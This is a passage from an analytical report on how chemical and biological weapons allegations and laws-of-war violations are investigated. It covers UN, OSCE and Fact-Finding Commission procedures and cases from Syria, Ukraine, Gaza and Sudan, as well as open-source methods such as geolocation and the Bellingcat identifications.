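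The mandate covers only the use of a weapon, not its development or stockpiling, so the mechanism could not address Russia's allegations about laboratories in Ukraine. *The Secretary-General's Mechanism for Investigation of Alleged Use* (Smidovich, 2021) reports that the parties to the BWC recognised the mechanism at their 2006 and 2011 conferences as an international means of investigating alleged biological attacks. The BWC Secretariat infers that the Security Council could refer a complaint made under Article VI of the BWC to the Secretary-General.

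For chemical weapons, the mechanism is now mostly a backup. The OPCW handles alleged chemical attacks unless they concern a country outside the CWC, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' overview, *Secretary-General's Mechanism for Investigation of Alleged Use of Chemical and Biological Weapons*. *The Verification Regime within and outside the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bertha, 2021) lists only four such countries: Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan.

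### From a report to a finding

Any UN member can start the procedure by reporting an alleged attack, even if it was not the victim and has not joined the BWC or CWC. The report should describe the place, the weather, the weapon, the symptoms and any samples. UNODA's *Updated Appendices to the UNSGM Guidelines & Procedures* contains a newer list, which adds what first aroused suspicion and, if the state wishes, who may have been responsible.

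The Secretary-General judges whether the information is sufficient, conclusive and credible, with help from expert consultants if necessary, and can ask the reporting state to clarify it within 24 to 36 hours. The guidelines set a target of 24 hours for deciding on a visit and another 48 for sending the team, so investigators could in theory leave three days after a complete report arrives. No council of states can vote to stop an investigation, but the Secretary-General is not required to start one, and may find it hard to ignore the wishes of the Security Council's permanent members, whose support is needed for most other business.

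The host country can also refuse. Under the guidelines, states "should be called upon not to refuse", which is about the strongest wording the experts could adopt. If the team cannot get in, the Secretary-General should tell every UN member and look for evidence in neighbouring countries, much as Ezz's group did in Thailand. The Secretary-General should also keep looking for a chance to visit later. Failing that, the UN can assess what the accuser sent, while acknowledging that it is unverified.

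A host state that agrees to an investigation should let the investigators move freely and interview anyone they need to. It may send an observer and receive duplicate samples, provided that neither interferes with the work. The investigators prepare up to three sets of samples and include hidden control samples, as the OPCW does. Two laboratories analyse their sets at once, and a third normally analyses its set only if the first two results are inconclusive or contradict each other.

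The team's report should state how far the evidence supports the allegation, and may estimate the probability that the attack took place. Team members who disagree can record their own opinions. A similar provision might have reduced the controversy over the OPCW's Douma investigation. The Secretary-General sends the results to all UN member states, and governments decide how to respond to any offender.

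### Mozambique and Azerbaijan

In two early investigations under the guidelines, both in 1992, UN teams did not confirm a chemical attack. Mozambique's government said that a chemical weapon had struck its troops in January during the civil war. UN specialists arrived about two months later and could not establish that such a weapon had been used. An incapacitating chemical might have caused the soldiers' symptoms, but severe heat could explain much of what they suffered. That summer, Azerbaijan accused Armenian forces of using chemical weapons, and a UN team reported seeing no evidence of this.

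A negative finding can still be useful. Azerbaijan's accusation might have encouraged its own forces to retaliate in kind, and a quick visit from outsiders made the accusation harder to sustain. The Mozambican case is less satisfactory, because after two months the specialists had little chance of finding any chemical that breaks down quickly.

### Syria, 2013

On 20 March 2013 the Syrian government asked Ban Ki-moon, then Secretary-General, to investigate an attack the day before at Khan al-Asal, near Aleppo. It said rebels had fired a rocket containing a poisonous chemical at a government-held area. Ban agreed the next day and soon appointed Åke Sellström, a Swedish scientist, to lead a team drawn from the OPCW and the World Health Organization. Syria had not yet joined the CWC, so the OPCW could not have acted alone.

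France and Britain asked Ban to investigate other sites where they suspected government attacks. Ban wanted access to other sites, but Syria insisted that the team investigate only Khan al-Asal. An advance party waited in Cyprus while the two sides argued. Syria's position was self-serving, but it had an argument, since it had invited the UN to one place and now faced inspectors with a much wider brief. Ban could reply that the mandate let any member state report an attack, and that the host was not entitled to choose which reports the UN took seriously.

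The UN and Syria agreed in July on visits to Khan al-Asal and two other places. The team reached Damascus on 18 August, 151 days after Syria's request, and by then rebels had captured Khan al-Asal.

Early on 21 August, rockets hit several rebel-held suburbs in the Ghouta area, a few miles from the investigators' hotel, and released a gas that killed hundreds of people. The team could not go there because its agreement with Syria did not cover the new sites. Angela Kane, the UN's head of disarmament, flew to Damascus to negotiate access, which the government granted on 25 August. The army and the rebels agreed to stop fighting for five hours a day so that the investigators could work.

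On 26 August snipers fired on the team's convoy on its way to Moadamiyah, west of the city, but the investigators carried on in a replacement vehicle. They visited Zamalka and Ein Tarma, to the east, on 28 and 29 August. They interviewed more than 50 survivors and medical workers, took 30 environmental samples and collected blood from 34 survivors with symptoms. They also measured rocket parts and impact craters. The team warned that someone might have tampered with the evidence, because people had walked over the sites before it arrived and some were carrying munitions around while it worked.

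Blood samples from most of the survivors tested showed exposure to sarin, and most of the environmental samples contained sarin or its breakdown products. Tampering could hardly explain both results, though it could explain a rocket fragment in the wrong place. The mission's report, which Ban presented on 16 September, 26 days after the attack, found "clear and convincing evidence" that surface-to-surface rockets had delivered sarin. The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission later took more than five years to report on Kafr Zeita.

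The investigators returned to Syria in late September and published a final report in December. They had examined seven of the 16 alleged incidents reported to the UN.

| Place | Date in 2013 | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Khan al-Asal | 19 March | Credible information supported the allegation, but the team could not verify it independently |
| Sheikh Maqsoud | 13 April | Not corroborated |
| Saraqib | 29 April | Evidence suggested small-scale use |
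| Ghouta | 21 August | Clear and convincing evidence of large-scale use |
| Bahariya | 22 August | Not corroborated |
| Jobar | 24 August | Probable small-scale use against soldiers |
| Ashrafiyat Sahnaya | 25 August | Evidence suggested small-scale use against soldiers |

The inquiry reached no firm conclusion about Khan al-Asal, the incident that had prompted it. Sellström's team never visited the site, and five months of negotiation had prevented it from collecting its own samples there. Governments, including Russia's, had submitted results from samples collected at Khan al-Asal or elsewhere in Syria, but the team could not verify the chain of custody.

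### The question the team could not answer

Ban limited the mission to determining whether chemical weapons had been used, not who had used them. The mechanism itself does not impose this limit. Under the 1989 guidelines, experts who come across information about a weapon's origin should report it, and laboratories should note impurities that might help to trace it. The 1986 mission, whose host was the victim, had named Iraq. In 2013 the host was one of the suspects, and an inquiry that might name it would have had even more trouble getting into the country.

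The report still included the directions from which two rockets had come. Human Rights Watch plotted them on a map, and the lines crossed at a Republican Guard base about six miles away. Rocket specialists later argued that the larger type of rocket could not have flown that far. This weakens the evidence that the base was the launch site, but it doesn't rule out the army, which might have fired from somewhere closer.

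The Syrian government applied to join the CWC two days before Ban presented the report, under an American threat of air strikes and a deal between the United States and Russia, so the report cannot be credited with disarming Syria. Later OPCW and UN teams took on the work of identifying perpetrators.

### Readiness for a biological attack

UNODA's *The Secretary-General's Mechanism for Investigation of Alleged Use* records that Ban ordered a review of lessons from the mission in December 2013. Some of the main lessons do not apply to biological attacks. Sellström could borrow trained inspectors from the OPCW, but the BWC has none. People in Ghouta knew within minutes that something terrible had happened, whereas the first victims of a biological attack might think they had flu.

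The UNODA appendices, which experts revised in 2007 with biology in mind, allow for the possibility that an attack began days or weeks before anyone requests an investigation. By then doctors will have treated patients with antibiotics, health workers may have disinfected the site, and local laboratories will hold the best early samples. The UN team would have to decide whether to trust those samples, retest them or take new ones. Even identifying the microbe with certainty might not show that anyone had released it, because many potential weapons agents also cause natural outbreaks. Investigators would need to reconstruct who fell ill, where and when, and judge whether the pattern was plausible without an attack.

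The roster is large, but training reaches only a few experts at a time. In July 2026 the roster contained 649 qualified experts, 139 consultants and 102 laboratories, according to UNODA's newsletter *The Secretary-General's Mechanism* (2026). A basic course in Johannesburg that month took 16 experts and was the seventh since 2022. If the others were about the same size, roughly 110 people have taken the course in that time, about a sixth of the number of experts now on the roster. Another 11 experts went to Thailand in May to learn how to cope with checkpoints, injuries and captivity.

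A mission needs perhaps 15 or 20 people, so a small trained core could be enough if its members can leave at two days' notice and include the right specialists. But they have never worked together, which is less reassuring. The Stimson Center's *Report of a Workshop on Preparing for Biological Weapons Investigations* (2026) contrasts the roster with the OPCW's permanent staff and recommends assuming, when planning a mission, that the site will be dangerous and the host uncooperative. Veterans of earlier missions told the workshop that a minister's consent rarely guarantees that lower-level officials will cooperate.

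The laboratories present a similar problem. A government puts a laboratory on the list by nominating it, so being listed does not prove competence in the way that OPCW designation is meant to. Germany's Robert Koch Institute tests participating laboratories with samples of unknown content. It sent out toxins in June 2026 and planned to send bacteria and viruses in November. Under the 1989 guidelines, only the Secretary-General should see the UN's own assessment of each laboratory, which may save governments embarrassment but makes it harder for outsiders to judge a disputed result. Spiez Laboratory (2025), a Swiss government institute that hosts yearly workshops for the network, warns that the network depends on continued support from member states.

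The Mechanism has little funding, though it may have to investigate the start of a pandemic. According to the Stimson Center, the UN's regular budget pays for one part-time staff member, and donors pay for three more. Britain gave another $847,500 in March 2026. An accused state can also object that the Mechanism relies on a few donors, most of them Western, even if those donors have no say in an investigation.

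### Who may change the guidelines

The guidelines are older than most of the methods a biological investigation would use. Their final paragraphs allow the Secretary-General to update the technical appendices with the help of consultants and send them to member states, as happened in 2007. Changes to the main text go to the General Assembly if it asks for them.

Russia has argued that governments should have more control over any revision. In 2020 it proposed a resolution on the subject in the General Assembly's disarmament committee, which voted it down. Russia's view has some merit, since a state is more likely to admit investigators under rules it helped to write. Its opponents feared that a general review would be used to restrict the Secretary-General's freedom to act, for instance by giving the Security Council a say. That seems the greater risk, because the provisions most in need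 of updating are about sampling and analysis, and the Secretary-General can already revise those without reopening the question of who decides.

There was no public sign in 2025 or 2026 of a new investigation or a change to the main guidelines. UNODA spent the first half of 2026 updating the roster, training experts and presenting the mechanism to health officials. It arranged its first workshop for expert consultants in Geneva in September, and scheduled a pilot simulation of an investigation for 30 November to 4 December in Brindisi, Italy.

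## The International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission and bodies that need no consent

The UN investigators in Syria in 2013 could go only where the government let them. The International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, a permanent body that examines alleged violations of the laws of war, has depended even more on consent. It has carried out two inquiries since 1991. Over roughly the same period, governments have started more than 50 inquiries under two human rights procedures that do not need the accused state's consent.

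### Article 90

The Commission's legal basis is Article 90 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that extended the Geneva Conventions' protection of people caught up in wars between states. According to Braverman's *Fact-Finding in International Law* (2026), some governments at the drafting conference wanted compulsory inquiries, while others considered them an intolerable encroachment on their sovereignty. The two sides compromised by letting each state choose whether to accept such inquiries.

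A state party can accept the Commission's authority in advance, but this acceptance applies only towards other states that have done the same. If two such states go to war, either can demand an inquiry without the other's further consent. According to a fact sheet from the International Committee of the Red Cross, a state outside the war can also request one if it has accepted the Commission's authority. In all other cases, a party to the conflict must make the request and the other parties concerned must consent.

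Braverman thinks a state that has accepted the Commission's competence in advance would also have to submit to an inquiry requested by a state that has not. Verfassungsblog's *The Sleeping Beauty Has Awoken* (2024) rejects this reading because it would treat the two states unequally. That seems right, since advance acceptance under Article 90 applies only in relation to states "accepting the same obligation".

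The accepting states elect the Commission's 15 members for five-year terms. The members include doctors, judges, diplomats and military experts. The Commission may inquire into any alleged serious violation of the Conventions or the protocol. It may also use its "good offices", meaning informal diplomatic help, to restore respect for these treaties. It reports its findings to the parties in confidence unless they agree to publish them.

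The International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission was formed in 1991, after 20 states had accepted its authority. In 2025 it told the UN that 78 of the protocol's 175 parties had accepted it, most recently Andorra and Honduras. That is 45% of the parties, but both sides in a dispute must have accepted, so the Commission's authority covers only about 20% of possible pairs of parties. Several states that often fight abroad or face accusations, including the United States and Israel, are outside the system altogether.

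In October 2019, Russia withdrew the Soviet Union's acceptance of the Commission's competence. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Press release on the withdrawal of the declaration* (2019) gave as reasons that the Commission had not functioned effectively and that most parties to the protocol had not accepted its competence. According to UNIAN's *Kremlin publishes law revoking Protocol Additional to 1949 Geneva Conventions* (2019), the law confirming the withdrawal also cited Russia's payments to a body with no Russian member and the possible abuse of the Commission's powers. The complaint about inactivity was fair, but it is hard to reconcile with the fear of abuse. Russia remains a party to the protocol and can still consent to an inquiry case by case.

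### The hospital in Kunduz

On 3 October 2015 an American gunship repeatedly struck a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF). By early counts, 22 people died. President Barack Obama apologised and American officials called the strike a mistake, but MSF called it a war crime and appealed for the Commission to investigate.

The Commission wrote to both governments to offer its services. Swissinfo's *Plans in place for Afghan bombing probe* reported that it had already drafted a plan and that five or seven of its members could have started within days. Thilo Marauhn, then its first vice-president, said that it could not act unless one of the governments asked. Neither government had accepted the Commission's authority in advance, nor did either agree to an inquiry. The White House said it was confident that the American military would give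 a "full accounting" of its own strike.

The Commission had made similar offers over conflicts involving Russia, Georgia, Ukraine, Israel and the Palestinians, without success. Marco Sassòli, a professor of international law in Geneva, told Swissinfo that the system's "greatest weakness" was that states had to agree to be investigated.

### The mine near Pryshyb

The request for the Commission's first inquiry came from an international organisation, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), rather than a state. The OSCE has 57 member states, including Russia and Ukraine, and in 2017 it had unarmed monitors on both sides of the front line in eastern Ukraine. On 23 April that year, an explosion hit one of their armoured vehicles near Pryshyb, in a part of the Luhansk region held by Russian-backed separatists. It killed a paramedic and injured the two other people on board.

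The next day the separatists said they had found the hideout of a Ukrainian sabotage group 500–700 metres from the spot, according to Interfax's *OSCE vehicle blown up in Luhansk region by Three Ukrainian saboteurs* (2017). Ukraine opened a criminal investigation and treated the explosion as terrorism. Austria, which chaired the OSCE that year, suggested using the Commission, and the OSCE and the Commission signed an agreement on 18 May.

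Alfredo Labbé, a Chilean ambassador and the Commission's vice-president, led the team. Its members questioned witnesses, read documents, inspected the site and the wrecked vehicle, and analysed the injuries. They warned that some evidence might have disappeared before they reached the site. The OSCE's *Executive Summary of the Report of the Independent Forensic Investigation* gives their main findings:

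- The explosive was most likely a Russian-made TM-62M anti-tank mine with a pressure fuse.
- Someone had probably laid it only a day or two earlier, because heavy vehicles used the track and would have set off an older mine.
- The monitors were probably not the target, since they seldom used the track and had planned the patrol late.
- Any recent laying of anti-vehicle mines there broke the laws of war, because civilians were known to use the road.

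The inquiry did not identify who laid the mine, and its mandate excluded criminal responsibility. The type of mine is weak evidence of who laid it, since Ukraine's army also had such mines. But the finding that the monitors were probably not the target made the separatists' story of a plot against them much less likely.

The OSCE published the two-page summary on 7 September, 137 days after the explosion. The full report went only to the OSCE's Secretary General and its Permanent Council, where all 57 member states sit, including the two with the most at stake. Braverman credits the inquiry with calming tensions and making room for private talks about mines. This is plausible, but nothing in the published summary confirms it, and she could not obtain the full report.

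### The strike on the aid convoy in Gaza

On 1 April 2024 Israeli drones hit a convoy of the charity World Central Kitchen in Gaza, killing seven aid workers. The Commission offered its good offices to six governments, and only Poland, which had lost a citizen, accepted. Marauhn, by then the Commission's president, signed an agreement with the Polish foreign minister in June. The Commission delivered a confidential report on 18 October 2024, according to the Polish government's *Report of the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission* (2025).

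Poland was neither the accused state nor the government of the territory. According to Braverman, the Commission did not have the consent of all the parties to the conflict in either of its two cases. The Commission calls both missions good offices and holds that the consent rule applies only to an "enquiry". But its own rules of procedure describe good offices as something to consider after an enquiry, which suggests that the same conditions should apply to both. The UN General Assembly's practice lends some support to the Commission's position, since it has mentioned the two tasks separately for two decades and has welcomed the 2017 mission.

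The Commission's reading looks strained, but it probably does little harm to an absent state, because good offices give the investigators no right to enter its territory or see its files. This limit matters in the Polish case. According to Anadolu Agency, a Polish deputy foreign minister said in 2025 that Israel had not cooperated with his government's inquiry and that Poland could not establish anything more. In August 2026 Israel told Poland that its military authorities had ended their own investigation. The Polish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *MFA statement* (2026) records that Poland summoned the Israeli ambassador and was still asking for explanations and materials. The Commission's report, by then almost two years old, had evidently not provided the missing information.

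There was no public sign of a third mission in 2025 or 2026. The Commission has told the UN that it could examine attacks on peacekeepers, which would be similar to its 2017 mission. The accepting states were due to elect the Commission's 15 members on 20 November 2026, according to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission* (2026).

### The Moscow Mechanism

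The OSCE normally decides by consensus, so any member can block a decision about itself. Its members made an exception in Moscow in 1991, when they agreed that a small group of states could send experts to investigate human rights in another state without its consent. *The Moscow Mechanism of the OSCE* (Benedek, 2025) sets out the rules. Benedek wrote two of the experts' reports alone and a third with two colleagues.

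| Situation | Who can start it | Who chooses the experts | Time to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| The host state invites a mission, by itself or at others' request | The host, or any state if the host agrees | The host | Preferably 3 weeks |
| The accused state does not invite one | One state with at least 5 others, normally after written questions | Each side picks one and they agree on a third | 2 weeks |
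| "Particularly serious threat" to human rights | One state with at least 9 others, without prior questions | Each side picks one and they agree on a third | 2 weeks |

If the accused state does not name an expert within six days, the accusers' expert works alone. No expert may be a national of the accusing or accused state. The accused state gets two weeks to comment on the report before the Permanent Council discusses it, and the OSCE then normally publishes it. The accused state cannot stop the report, even by refusing to admit the experts. The states that asked for the mission pay for it.

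The OSCE counted 15 uses of the Moscow Mechanism up to February 2024, although one of them, a Russian request over NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999, produced no known report. There have been at least three more. In July 2025, 41 states asked for an inquiry into Russia's treatment of Ukrainian prisoners of war. On 29 January 2026, 24 states started one on Georgia, according to Caucasus Watch's *OSCE Activates the Moscow Mechanism* (2026). On 14 May, 41 states started another on Russia's indoctrination of Ukrainian children. *Ukraine appoints three experts following the invocation of the OSCE Moscow Mechanism* (2026), published by ODIHR, the OSCE's human rights office, lists Georgia among those 41 states, although the Georgian politician Shalva Papuashvili had mocked the mechanism in January.

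Ukraine invited all six inquiries about the war on its territory, so it chose all the experts. The invitation made Russia's consent unnecessary, but Ukraine's choice of experts gave Russia an easy objection to the results. Russia and Belarus have refused to cooperate with inquiries into their conduct, arguing that the mechanism is obsolete.

Without access, the experts rely on refugees, local human rights groups, reports by other organisations and satellite images. Benedek wrote his 2018 report on Chechnya and his 2020 report on Belarus this way, as the sole expert with two weeks for each. A 1993 mission to Serbia and Montenegro produced no report because the Yugoslav government would not cooperate. Short deadlines can limit an investigation even when the host cooperates. The first Ukrainian mission in 2022 had three weeks and could not examine the killings at Bucha in depth, so the same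 states asked for a second mission.

### Commissions of the Human Rights Council

The UN Human Rights Council has 47 elected member states and decides by simple majority, with no veto. Its founding resolution directs it to address violations and respond promptly to emergencies. Governments generally accept this mandate as authority to set up commissions of inquiry, according to the International Peace Institute (2017). A commission usually consists of a few independent experts supported by UN staff. It reports publicly, often names those responsible, and recommends what should happen to them.

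Braverman counts 79 inquiries that UN bodies have set up since 1963. The Council set up 36 of them, although it has existed only since 2006. The state concerned expressly consented to just five of the 79, the latest in Timor-Leste in 2006.

The Council can create a commission over a government's objection but cannot make that government admit it, so the results depend on where the evidence is, as they do for the OPCW. The commission on Ukraine, created on 4 March 2022, could visit graves, ruins and places of detention because Ukraine let it in. By October it had conducted 191 interviews, in person and remotely, and had found that Russia made indiscriminate attacks on Chernihiv. The Geneva Academy (2011) found that states were more likely to cooperate with inquiries that the Security Council had ordered under its binding powers.

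Braverman objects that the commission could not know what Russian commanders knew when they ordered the strikes, or what military advantage they expected. This limits some findings, because whether a strike that harms civilians is lawful depends partly on that information. It matters less for findings of torture or the killing of prisoners, which no military advantage can justify. Survivors can also describe these crimes from abroad, whereas a hidden weapons stock may have no witnesses outside the site.

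### Why governments left the Commission idle

The Commission was ready to investigate Kunduz and MSF wanted it to, but the consent rule let two governments stop the inquiry by doing nothing. Both of the Commission's inquiries began only after it had found a way around the rule.

But the rule does not explain why Ukraine and its allies did not use the Commission after Russia seized Crimea in 2014. Ukraine had accepted the Commission's authority around 1990, and the Soviet acceptance bound Russia until October 2019. Braverman writes that the 2017 mission could not have gone ahead as a formal enquiry without Russia's consent, but Russia's acceptance was still in force then. The OSCE could not demand an enquiry because it was not a state. Ukraine and the other states that had accepted the Commission's authority could have demanded one for more than five years, but none did. Russia denied that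 its troops were fighting in eastern Ukraine and would probably have kept the investigators out, but its accusers could at least have put that refusal on record.

Confidentiality may be part of the reason. It makes the Commission less useful to an accuser who wants to convince other governments, and Ukraine has repeatedly chosen procedures that end in a public report. The parties can agree to publish, as the OSCE did with its summary, but the accused may refuse. In theory, confidentiality should make an accused state more willing to agree to an inquiry, but the United States did not agree when offered a confidential one in 2015.

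Competition from human rights bodies seems a weaker explanation. ICRC's *The Independent Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission* (2018) suggests that governments already dealing with a human rights inquiry have less reason to turn to the Commission, and that many know little about it. But the Commission was just as idle in the 15 years before the Human Rights Council existed. Governments also seem willing to use more than one inquiry at once, since Ukraine's supporters have used the Council and the Moscow Mechanism at the same time.

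Removing the consent rule would not have guaranteed the Commission much work either. The Moscow Mechanism has allowed inquiries under essentially the same rules since 1993, but few governments wanted to start one before 2018. States used the mechanism only three times from 1994 to 2017, counting the doubtful Russian request, and then at least 11 times between 2018 and May 2026, mostly against Russia and Belarus.

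## Evidence from open sources and civil society

Reporters and researchers can investigate an alleged breach without a request from any government or permission from the accused. They work largely from open-source evidence, meaning material anyone can obtain, such as published video, satellite images and leaked or purchased records. Most of what the public knows about the alleged chlorine weapons in Sudan came from reporters, because the United States published very little to support its accusation.

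### Turning a video into evidence

An investigator who finds an online video of a yellow cloud over a military base has to save it quickly, because social media companies remove graphic footage and people delete their own posts. The common standard for this work is the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), which the UN human rights office (OHCHR) wrote with the University of California, Berkeley. If the video might be used in court, the investigator should capture at least the web address, the page's source code and a dated image of the whole page.

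The investigator should also record who saved the file and when, and compute its hash, a short code that a formula derives from the file's contents. If anyone later changes even a single pixel, the code will no longer match. The investigator stores the original and works on a copy. A hash does much the same job as the seal on an OPCW sample and has the same weakness, since it can't reveal changes made before the investigator saved the file.

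To find where a photo or video was taken, investigators match features such as a road junction or a row of storage tanks to satellite images. Images of the same spot from before and after the alleged attack may also show when a crater appeared.

Working out when a video was filmed is harder. The posting date only sets the latest possible date. Shadows can narrow down the hour, because an object's height divided by the length of its shadow gives the tangent of the sun's angle above the horizon. If a pole's shadow is as long as the pole is tall, the sun is at 45 degrees. Near Khartoum in mid-September, this happens about three hours before and three hours after solar noon, and the shadow's direction shows whether it is morning or afternoon. But the sun follows almost the same path in late March, so shadows are a better guide to the hour than to the date. If the video shows rain or a dust storm,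 weather records may help with the date.

The investigator also examines the person who posted the video, including their other posts, income and any ties to one side of the conflict. OHCHR recommends considering early on what evidence would clear the accused. It also recommends keeping a record of the searches as well as the results, which lets another investigator repeat the work and look for mistakes.

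### The Skripal and Navalny suspects

In September 2018 Britain charged two Russians over the Salisbury poisoning under the names in their passports, Alexander Petrov and Ruslan Boshirov, which the police thought were false. Bellingcat, a group of online investigators, and The Insider, a Russian news site, obtained the men's passport files, which contained no history before 2009, and noticed that the passport numbers were only three apart. They then searched leaked Russian databases and compared photographs. By October they had identified the men as Anatoliy Chepiga and Alexander Mishkin, officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. British police gave the same names in 2021.

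Bellingcat and The Insider worked with Der Spiegel and CNN to investigate the 2020 poisoning of Alexei Navalny. They compared telephone records, some bought from Russian data sellers, with lists of airline passengers. In December 2020 they named a group of officers from the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, who had followed Navalny on more than 30 trips since 2017. President Vladimir Putin replied that the material came from American intelligence, but did not deny that Russian agents had been watching Navalny.

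The OPCW's visits after the Salisbury and Navalny poisonings identified the poison but not who used it. Journalists were able to name suspects using flight, telephone and passport records. Those records make it very unlikely that the suspects' links to the poisonings were coincidental, but they do not show who applied the poison or how.

### Counting the attacks in Syria

The Global Public Policy Institute (GPPi), a research institute in Berlin, tried to count every chemical attack of the Syrian war. Schneider and Lütkefend (2019), in *Nowhere to Hide*, confirmed at least 336. They blamed the Syrian government for 98% and Islamic State for 2%, according to WGBH's *More than 300 chemical attacks launched during Syrian civil war study says* (2019). By May 2020 they had accepted 349 of 519 reported attacks. The Joint Investigative Mechanism and the OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team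 have together identified the perpetrators of about a dozen attacks.

Lütkefend and Schneider (2020) explain in *Methodology* that they gave the most weight to UN and OPCW investigations. People who had dealt with the attacks directly, such as doctors and rescue workers, ranked second, followed by news media, human rights groups and others who had processed such reports. Social media posts ranked last. They gave each incident a confidence level from zero to three and counted those that scored at least one. When they could not tell whether reports described one attack or several, they counted one.

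The merging rule makes the total cautious, but the researchers also accepted that agreement between sources could make up for a weak method. Two organisations may agree because both spoke to the same doctor. GPPi collected no physical samples and could not visit the sites, so it depended on its partners to avoid such overlap. The count is therefore good evidence of a long campaign of chemical attacks, but an entry at the lowest confidence level would be a poor basis for accusing anyone of a particular attack.

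### Chlorine in Sudan

In October 2025 France 24 reported that Sudan's army had dropped chlorine near the Jaili oil refinery, north of Khartoum, on 5 and 13 September 2024. The army's opponents, the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), then held the area. The reporters located videos of metal containers beside small craters and of a yellow-green cloud, and they interviewed witnesses. Human Rights Watch's *Disturbing Reports of Sudan's Military Using Chlorine Gas* (2025) describes how the organisation independently checked the locations.

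France 24 used a serial number on one container to find a shipping document. The container had left India in July 2024 and travelled through Saudi Arabia to Port Sudan, where it went to a company headed by a Sudanese colonel. According to *Sudan Army Said to Use Chlorine as Weapon* (Kimball, 2026), the Indian exporter replied that the importer had promised to use the chlorine only to treat drinking water. That would be a legitimate reason to import it, since about 17 million people in Sudan lack safe water, but it does not explain how containers of this kind ended up beside craters at the front. Only the army had aircraft that could have dropped them.

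The Washington Post and The New York Times published a much larger collection of material on 5 September 2026. It held nearly 150 documents, images, videos and voice notes, and several thousand text messages, many apparently from senior officers' phones. The National's *Bomb tests and dead scorpions* (2026), from an Abu Dhabi newspaper, summarises what the two papers found:

- designs for munitions holding about 15 kg of chlorine and an explosive
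- a video of equipment for filling them from large cylinders
- a bomb rack inside an Antonov transport aircraft
- a video of a desert test, with observers cheering
- a commander's claim in October 2024 that the army had made nearly 300 munitions and kept most of them at Merowe airport

Three hundred such munitions would need only 4.5 tonnes of chlorine. Some of the chlorine reportedly came from a water treatment plant in Omdurman that aid organisations supplied, so import records alone would probably not reveal the programme.

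The files also describe an order from Burhan, the army chief, to "remove all traces" of the programme after the American accusation. The officer who reportedly received the order, Brigadier General Tariq Hussain, later appeared among the advisers to Sudan's national committee, which found no evidence of chemical weapons. If this account is accurate, the committee's finding is very weak evidence that no programme existed.

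Two former OPCW officials examined the material. Gareth Williams told The National that it looked "on the surface" like a chemical weapons programme, and that making a device to disperse toxic gas was already a breach of the treaty. Lennie Phillips agreed that the equipment was consistent with a programme but found too little information to tell whether anyone had used the weapons. He said investigators would have to ask people who were there what they "felt, smelt and saw".

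Other former OPCW officials had interviewed eight witnesses in Nairobi. According to The National's *Former watchdog officials further reveal Sudan Armed Forces use of chemical weapons* (2026), two of the witnesses described barrel-shaped objects overhead at the refinery, strange smells and breathing trouble. This supports France 24's account, but the witnesses spoke long after the attack, when press reports had already described it.

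The findings of the two investigations also match only in part. France 24 found industrial containers that had apparently fallen whole, while the later files mostly concern smaller munitions filled from such containers. The army may have used both, but the files are better evidence that it made weapons than that it dropped those particular containers on the refinery.

The Post consulted more than two dozen intelligence officials, inspectors and human rights experts, who all found the material credible but said that a conclusive judgement would require access to the suspected sites and witnesses. An expert quoted in RUSI's *Trove of documents reveals alleged chemical weapons stockpile in Sudan* (2026) also thought that images alone could not definitively verify the stockpile.

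### What the OPCW accepts

The OPCW's investigators in Syria used a lot of material that others had collected, because they often could not reach a site soon after an attack. For the Kafr Zeita case, the attribution team hired a specialist in geolocation and open-source research to check where photographs and videos were taken and examine the data embedded in the files. When someone else had taken a sample, the team wanted documents, footage, forensic analysis or testimony to support it.

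The team did not pay the organisations that put it in touch with witnesses, and it required them to ensure that nobody had pressured a witness to talk. It kept the files on a network with no outside connection, in a system that logged every movement of an item. According to the OPCW report, the conclusions rest on all the evidence together, not on any single piece.

The investigators considered whether the videos were fake. In one scenario, someone had placed an empty commercial cylinder at the site and filmed actors pretending to be ill. The chemical traces on the actual cylinder counted against this, and neither Syria nor any other state supplied credible evidence of staging. An investigator with only the videos could not have examined the cylinder and would have found the staging theory much harder to reject.

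The OPCW has no standing mission for Sudan like the one in Syria, so its staff can read press reports but cannot investigate them until a state asks.

A state may base a request for a challenge inspection on open-source evidence, since Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention does not restrict the source of the supporting information. The 31 governments needed to block such a request would find it awkward to call it frivolous if many specialists had found the evidence credible.

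### Partisans, leaks and fakes

Open-source evidence is selective, because investigators see only what someone chose to film and publish. A pro-RSF account posted the video of the yellow cloud in May 2025, about eight months after the alleged attack. The source and the delay are reasons to distrust the caption, but the buildings in the video still show its location. France 24 also found posts attesting to the same events from army supporters, who had no obvious reason to help the RSF. Selection distorts counts more, since attacks in places without doctors or cameras may never be recorded. GPPi's researchers suspected that the real number of attacks in Syria was significantly higher than their count.

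A different problem with leaked and purchased records is that the supplier might have altered them. Bellingcat's best protection was to compare several databases, including some that had been circulating before the poisonings and so could not have been forged to fit them. The Sudanese files lack this protection. Security officials from an unnamed Middle Eastern country supplied them, according to Semafor's *New dossier sheds light on Sudan chemical weapons allegations* (2026), so outsiders cannot judge that country's motives. Some countries in the region have ties to the war. UN investigators quoted in UNOG Newsroom's *HRC63* (2026) found that a network including people and companies in the United Arab Emirates had helped to supply the RSF.

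American officials had also used some of the same images in January 2025 to assess whether Sudan had chemical weapons, so the newspapers did not confirm the American accusation entirely independently. A similar difficulty arose in February 2026, when The Insider reported the finding of epibatidine in Navalny's samples. Its report passed on a government finding without making it easier to check. Meduza's *Scientists in five European countries confirmed that Alexey Navalny was killed* (2026) reports that Russia's foreign ministry demanded the test results.

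Critics can also point out that Germany's foreign ministry helped to fund GPPi's study, and that GPPi's *The Logic of Chemical Weapons Use in Syria* (2019) urged the United States and others to target Syria's helicopters. A reader may reasonably wonder whether researchers who wanted military action were strict enough about the evidence for it. Their best defence is that they published their method and most of their data, so a sceptic can challenge particular entries. But they withheld some data to protect their sources, and outsiders cannot check it.

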